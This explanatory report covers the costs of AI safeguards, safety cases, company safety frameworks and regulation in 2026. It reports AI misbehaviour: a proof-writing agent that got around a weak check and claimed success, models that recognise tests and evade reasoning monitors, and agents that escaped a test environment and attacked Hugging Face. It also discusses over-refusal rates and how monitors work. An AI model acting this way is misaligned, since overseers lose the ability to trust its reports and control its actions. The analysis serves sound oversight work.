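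Dickson's last objection is that it is hard to show that a proof applies to a particular machine. A customer can't easily confirm that a DNA synthesiser's circuits match the ones in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann agrees that outsiders need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question. Cryptographic methods and secure hardware might provide it, but she treats adapting them as unfinished work in her plan. A verified AI system would therefore still need something like the embedded evaluators discussed earlier.

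### Why ARIA changed its programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme. David Dalrymple, the framework paper's first author, launched the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The work began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work, such as managing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does.

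ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025, it cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for the programme. The programme's leadership said they would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because they now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA redirected the £18 million for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, were to run to their scheduled end.

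ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes its current focus as cybersecurity. Eight projects with £22 million in funding are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android phones.

ARIA's stated reasons for these changes were that AI had advanced faster than expected, that high-risk models might become openly available after all, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The changes were not a response to any failure to model the world, but the programme now concentrates on software, where models can be most exact and where Dickson also expects verification to help. The changes also show how much the original plan relied on regulation, because a verified gatekeeper gives no protection against a developer who releases a powerful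 model without one.

### AI that writes proofs

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, and it has since done so. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies the labour of writing proofs by hand as the main reason verified software is rare. AI can take over much of this labour because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a tireless but fallible source of candidate proofs for a checker that contains no AI. If 99 of a model's hundred attempts are wrong, the checker rejects them, and the remaining proof is as valid as an expert's.

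Researchers first built specialised systems for this task. On CoqGym, a general collection of theorems that includes pure mathematics, two such systems from 2026 proved 48 percent of a set of 100 and 33 percent of a set of about 11,900. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can replace these specialised systems and get better results. Companies may therefore get better at verification by using newer general models, as ARIA expected when it cancelled its own AI development. Harder tests are also appearing, such as *SWE-Proof* (2026), which requires models to fix real software problems and supply machine-checked proofs.

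*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that AI agents wrote and verified in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. The developers estimate that the cost of this level of assurance fell by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. The same reduction would cut seL4's 25 person-years to between 7.5 and 15 person-months. The comparison is loose because seL4 is a different kind of program and its team had to invent many of its tools.

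*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes another self-reported project, in which one person used a fleet of AI agents to prove a theorem from 1990 and submit a related chip design for manufacture. The work took weeks of evenings and weekends.

A Stony Brook University team had AI write much of the code for Vibecheck, one of the verifiers in the neural network competition. It finished second, settling 3,108 tasks in the main track against the winner's 3,164, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. The test was not independent, because Stanley Bak, who developed Vibecheck, also co-wrote the competition's report, but anyone can check the published results and scoring scripts. Good results on these tasks don't prove that Vibecheck is free of bugs, which is another reason to require proofs that a separate checker can confirm.

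### Costs that AI has not removed

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* concludes that AI has reduced the work of producing candidate proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work of establishing that they can be trusted. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives examples of why. A verified encoder for quantum-resistant cryptography was correct for only one of the settings it was supposed to support. Another verified program passed every proof requirement despite a transposition in how it derived cryptographic keys. As in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, the specifications did not rule these errors out. An agent also got around a weak check and then reported success, so checks have to withstand attempts to pass them without doing the work.

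This limits the savings. Suppose, for example, a verified program costs 100, with 80 spent on code and proofs and 20 on writing and reviewing the specification.

| Fall in the cost of code and proofs | Code and proofs | Specification and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 20-fold | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 40-fold | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The first improvement cuts the total by about three quarters. Doubling it saves only another 2, because nearly all of what remains is human work on the specification. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and part of ARIA's programme is research into ways to help people examine them. If a model writes both the specification and the proof, it may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore recommends reviewing specifications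 carefully and testing them, for instance with large numbers of random inputs. Human review could become the bottleneck if AI agents produce verified code faster than people can decide whether it meets the right requirements.

Even with that limit, cheaper proofs could change what companies do voluntarily. In the worked example at the start, the firm refused an engineering method that cost 2 million but would have bought it for less than 1 million. A fourfold fall in total cost would cut the price to 500,000, so the firm would adopt the method without any new law. Frontier developers already have a commercial reason to protect their models from theft and their computers from intruders, and proofs can help with both. Developers might use part of the gain to go faster, as in the models of competition.

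Proofs can also limit the damage from an AI system that nobody fully understands. If engineers verify the software that confines an AI agent to one computer, the confinement should hold however capable the agent is, provided the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The agent must still communicate with its users, and the proof would not stop it from giving them dangerous advice.

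## Measured costs of safeguards and safety cases for AI models

AI companies can't prove that a model will never give dangerous advice, so they filter, train and monitor their models and test how well this works. Some have published how much computing power these safeguards use, how much less useful they make the models, or how much delay they cause. Engineers have reduced the computing power some safeguards need to very little, but gathering evidence that a new model is safe still takes time.

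### Filters on conversations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes two filters for the company's Claude models. One checked the user's request, the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, and either could stop the exchange. The researchers trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Under chemical weapons, for instance, the list allowed high-school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals. An early prototype refused far more requests than the improved filters, which raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent and led it to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of real requests. The improved filters reduced the success rate of artificial jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent.

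Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared this design with three successors:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small filter first, then the full one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
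| Probe first, then the full filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Most of the saving comes from running the full filter on less traffic. In the third design, a small filter that uses a third as much compute as the full one reads everything and passes on about 10 percent. If the full filter uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the average is 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. The last design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces as it writes. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic to the full filter, so the average falls to 0.055 units, about an eighth of the third design's.

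Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.0. That fits the table, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 percent is about 0.8 percent. The same filter would add a larger percentage overhead to a smaller model.

The savings are better established than the gain in protection. The weakness rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. Even if the last design were no better than the first, there would be about a 12 percent chance of testers finding at most one weakness in their 198,000 attempts.

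Anthropic describes the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop. But the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent in the newer comparison, which makes the drop about a third. Refusal rates also depend partly on the score engineers choose as the threshold for triggering a filter. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

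The 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from a month-long trial that ended on 1 January 2026, in which the filter scored real traffic in the background. The figure covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and as an average over all users, it doesn't show whose requests would be refused. If 1 percent of requests concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on them, the filter would refuse 5 percent of those requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters.

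Refusals can also increase when a new model is easier to misuse. OpenAI adjusted the limits on high-risk requests for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well, according to its November 2026 safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If this led to more refusals, they probably affected security researchers and biologists most. Refusal rates by field would show this much better than a single average.

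### Monitoring agents

Monitoring AI agents takes much more computing power than a weapons filter, probably because it involves examining an agent's reasoning and its whole sequence of actions for theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which lightweight detectors run all the time and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by Astra's outside users, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that this takes significant computing power.

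The extra computing power a safeguard uses can be expressed as a delay. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's takeoff model, growth makes up for a 20 percent overhead in about seven weeks and for a 1 percent overhead in less than three days. In Gan's model of competing labs, arriving seven weeks later would lower a lab's odds against a rival by about 11 percent, which is a small handicap compared with a year's pause.

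### What safety training does to reasoning

Developers also train models to behave safely, which can make them worse at other things. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

Safety training has a "tax" only if it lowers a model's score on tests of its abilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured this in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO. Training on a set of direct refusals lowered each model's accuracy on reasoning problems by about 15 points. Another set of examples reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

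Much of this loss may occur because safety examples usually come from people or a different model, so they don't match the way the trained model reasons. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that rewrites the examples to match. Compared with ordinary safety training, it improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with one set of examples and 21.2 percent with another, while the models stayed as safe. Ordinary safety training had already made the comparison models less accurate, so these gains don't show that the loss disappeared. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to reduce the loss still left a slight one.

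*Safety Tax* applied safety training as a separate step after the models had learned to reason. Frontier developers can mix safety training with reasoning training, so the 15-point drop isn't an estimate of how much safety training lowers the performance of Claude or GPT.

### How a safety case works

A developer with good filters and test results still has to explain why they make a model safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that explains this for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Claims are statements the developer wants to establish, and evidence consists of trustworthy facts, such as test results. Arguments are the rules that lead from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the main claim.

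For example, a developer might claim that its models don't secretly work against it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, plans to check four smaller claims of this kind at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
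- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The evidence includes training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. The argument is that the four claims together make hidden subversion unlikely. The claims depend on each other, since a clean record in internal use is weak evidence if monitors would have missed an attempt. If the case needs all four claims, and an assessor treats them as independent and is 90 percent sure of each, the assessor should be only about 66 percent sure that all four hold.

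A simpler kind of safety case rests on a model's inability to do harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used this "inability" argument for cyberattacks and treated it as a near-term priority. OpenAI can no longer rely on this argument for cyberattacks because it rates GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It now has to show that its safeguards work or that the model won't attempt an attack, and both are harder to establish than inability.

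*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. AI companies mainly take from aviation and nuclear power the principle that whoever wants to run a system bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this principle to development and deployment. But aircraft and reactor engineers can draw on long records of how parts fail, while each new frontier model may fail in new ways. Even in aviation, an assessment can rest on a bad assumption, as the 737 MAX's did about pilots' reaction times.

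### OpenAI's proposal

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for results, which can teach it to earn the reward by cheating. OpenAI would like the documentation to be a full safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that new complexity at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

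The proposal covers alignment (training a model to act as intended), containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, keep testing containment for gaps, and store unalterable records of agents' activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be held accountable for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

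The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model, and the reviewers work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure whether the measures would be enough but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

### Models that recognise tests

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. If a model misbehaves in one task in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 tests find no misbehaviour is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 percent, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000. That evidence is weaker if the model recognises the tests, because it may then behave better than it would in real use.

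If the model recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in them, only 300 tests are informative. The same clean result then rules out only rates above about one in 100, and the developer would need 30,000 tests to get back to the original limit.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz describes the older model as already highly aware of tests, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning. The calculation needs a rate, but OpenAI's comparison gives only the direction of change. Counting visible signs would give only a minimum if models can recognise tests silently. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. That weakens the fourth claim in the example above, as well as the second.

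OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set levels that block further progress. They also recommend hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Internal use avoids some of the problem of test recognition because the tasks are real, but it produces evidence only as fast as people use the model.

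### When evidence takes longer than development

OpenAI said in August 2026 that stronger security for its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while smaller runs produced evidence about safety. By November it had introduced safety cases, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it said that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" because they call for stronger evidence throughout training.

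Outside assessments take time too. Apollo plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a model could have a successor before a four-month assessment of it was finished. Some findings would carry over, especially those about monitoring, but the assessors would have to check whether the new model behaved like the old one.

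A safeguard with a low safety tax conflicts little with speed if a developer can add it to each new model with little new testing. A filter that adds 1 percent to computing costs comes close to this, and a developer might adopt it even without a new law.

The conflict between safety and speed remains when the evidence has to come from the new model itself. Suppose a lab needs three months to train a model and two months to gather evidence before it may start the next one, so it can complete a model every five months. If AI tools cut training to one month, the cycle falls to three months, and gathering evidence takes up two thirds of it instead of two fifths. The lab then has a stronger incentive to cut the testing short, even if its safeguards are free to run.

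More testers working in parallel could shorten those two months. OpenAI also has its strongest models search for gaps in its containment, but it then has to trust those models to report what they find. Gathering evidence faster would resemble a faster-rising threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But if capabilities improve faster than developers can gather evidence, a developer that wants a sound safety case has to slow its training or wait between runs.

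## How AI companies have kept their own safety rules

AI developers still largely decide for themselves whether to wait for safety evidence before going further. The leading companies have published rules for making that decision, and have revised several of them as competition grew.

### From a dangerous capability to a safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company tests a new model for abilities such as helping novices make biological weapons. It assigns the model a risk level based on the results and promises not to release it without the safeguards for that level.

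In May 2025, Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might give novices this kind of help, so the company applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse* describes these as filters on conversations and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them as a precaution and had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, according to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*. The framework worked well in this case because Anthropic responded to uncertainty by adding protection.

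The same release went against an older promise. In 2023 Anthropic said that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4 and the tests to warn that level 4 was near. The policy in force in May 2025 had thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If a company revises its rules in time, it can comply with the current version and still break a promise that people relied on.

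Executives usually make the final decisions on safety. Anthropic had set up an executive risk council by March 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no procedure that ties release decisions to whether a threshold has been crossed.

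Those executives may also have little evidence to go on. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 17 percent of the staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would contain no dissenters about 5 percent of the time. METR also objected to the survey's framing and thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced any researcher. These objections concern the strength of Anthropic's evidence and don't establish that the risk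 was high.

### Scoring companies from public documents

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scored a point for each question where its own public documents showed it had done what it promised.

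The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the other five averaged a little over 50 percent.

A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise without documenting it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish reports, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, and Apple had only five months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. High scores are also ambiguous, because a company may have done the same things without making the commitments.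 Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as compliance and require companies to report it.

For the latest Future of Life Institute index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They graded against an absolute standard, and the highest possible score was 4.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
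|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the first five places. Careful companies may be more open, but taking part in the survey is also one of the indicators, so it raises a company's score directly. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which measures its opinions rather than its conduct. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The index is useful for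 distinguishing a company with a detailed framework from one with none, but the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba isn't meaningful.

Public documents can also leave out the most important facts. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI's publications covered at most about a third of the incidents.

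Even a promise that includes a number can be hard to check. OpenAI pledged at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, who had led safety research there, said the company did not keep this promise, and that Altman reaffirmed the pledge in 2024. An auditor would need OpenAI's computing records and a definition of safety work to determine whether the company kept it.

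### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Rodriguez's summary of the policy, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", leaves out these conditions.

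Such a clause can reasonably be defended. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere without safeguards, OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm, while its customers still have to put up with refusals. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The models of competition partly support this argument, since in Gan's model one lab acting alone achieved a little under a third of the benefit of a common slowdown. But that is still a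 substantial benefit, and the new condition is rarely met. If every company adopted the policy, it could require at most one of them to pause at any time, and none in a close race.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and called this kind of change a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments had set up a durable alternative. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither had said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would judge.

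Amodei has since promised that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had not explained why he thinks the company would notice when that happened and then stop.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Rodriguez also says OpenAI's testers told the company that they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, "and OpenAI released it anyway". She says Astra recognised tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

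The claim that Astra could often recognise tests fits other accounts, including Mowshowitz's, discussed in the previous section. The claim about the testers' verdict is weaker because Rodriguez neither names nor quotes the testers. METR does not appear to be among them. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* goes from GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, with no entry for Astra in between. The claim is also only that the testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, not that they found it dangerous.

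An inconclusive test result matters most when the developer must prove that its model is safe, as in a safety case. Most frameworks instead require a safeguard once tests reveal a dangerous capability or the company suspects one. A model that behaves well because it recognises the tests may never trigger that requirement. Companies could close this gap by treating frequent test recognition as a reason for stricter safeguards, just as Anthropic treated its doubts about Opus 4.

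In a separate complaint in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group believes this may have broken California's AI safety law. The accusation comes from the group, not a regulator.

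### What outside evaluators may see

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who see only the finished model miss too much. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it sells this kind of expertise, but the attack supports it because it happened before the model's release.

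The investigation of that attack showed how limited outside access could be. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

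In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to give embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto on findings about risk. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them in public |
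| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to and can withhold information, for example for security reasons | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

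CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms at Anthropic. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the pledge, but it covers only one evaluator.

The access that OpenAI gives falls further short of its pledge. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Another group, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme and calls all four assessors credible,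 but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and plans further embedded work.

Limited access can still produce useful criticism. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Later that year, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

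An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access and computing credits. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Boeing's authorized representatives had a similar conflict of interest, because Boeing paid them.

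Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The terms in the table cover what evaluators may see and publish, but not what a company must do about a bad finding. Fudenberg and Koh had in mind using embedded evaluators to show rivals how much progress a company has made, but the evaluators' reports concentrate on risk and may not show this.

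### An accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

The accord still improves on the 2023 commitments. Like Responsible Care in its early years, those commitments had no outside check on whether companies kept them. But in Gan's model, audits without a limit on speed do not stop the race.

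A modest accord can make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise. OpenAI presented its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, but Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-level access.

### When a promise becomes a duty

Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Several governments have begun to turn the companies' promises into law.

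California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law makes it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but the company still writes them, and enforcement gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the regulator and use another "for real". A less suspicious explanation is that lawyers want an enforceable document to contain only what the company is sure it can do.

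SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, called the narrower scope a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

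New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. As of December 2026, both laws are too new to show whether legal duties change what companies do.

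The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, cites much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during tests, but missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had already escaped. On this theory, a company can be liable for a misleading safety promise even if no AI law required it to make one.

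OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, a claim that will be harder to prove than a missed warning.

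The fines alone would hardly change OpenAI's incentives. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total at most $400,000 if the court counted one violation by each defendant for each of 80 incidents. The court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged conduct and change its practices, and a court order on how the company tests its models could cost far more than the fines.

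### Whether the market rewards safety

Companies might keep their safety rules even if no court enforced them, provided that safety won them staff or business, and Amodei says it does. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

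This is one executive's recollection rather than measured data. Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about them. A better test would compare how many candidates accept job offers, or how many customers renew their contracts, before and after a company's safety record changes.

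Insurers could reward companies more directly, as they did with nuclear plants, but they would need a grade that predicts losses. The safety index doesn't provide one, because its scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. Premiums based on the index would also partly reward companies for answering a survey.

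## Pauses and delays at AI companies in 2026

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none did. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense at the time because nobody knew what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares research on their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers far more.

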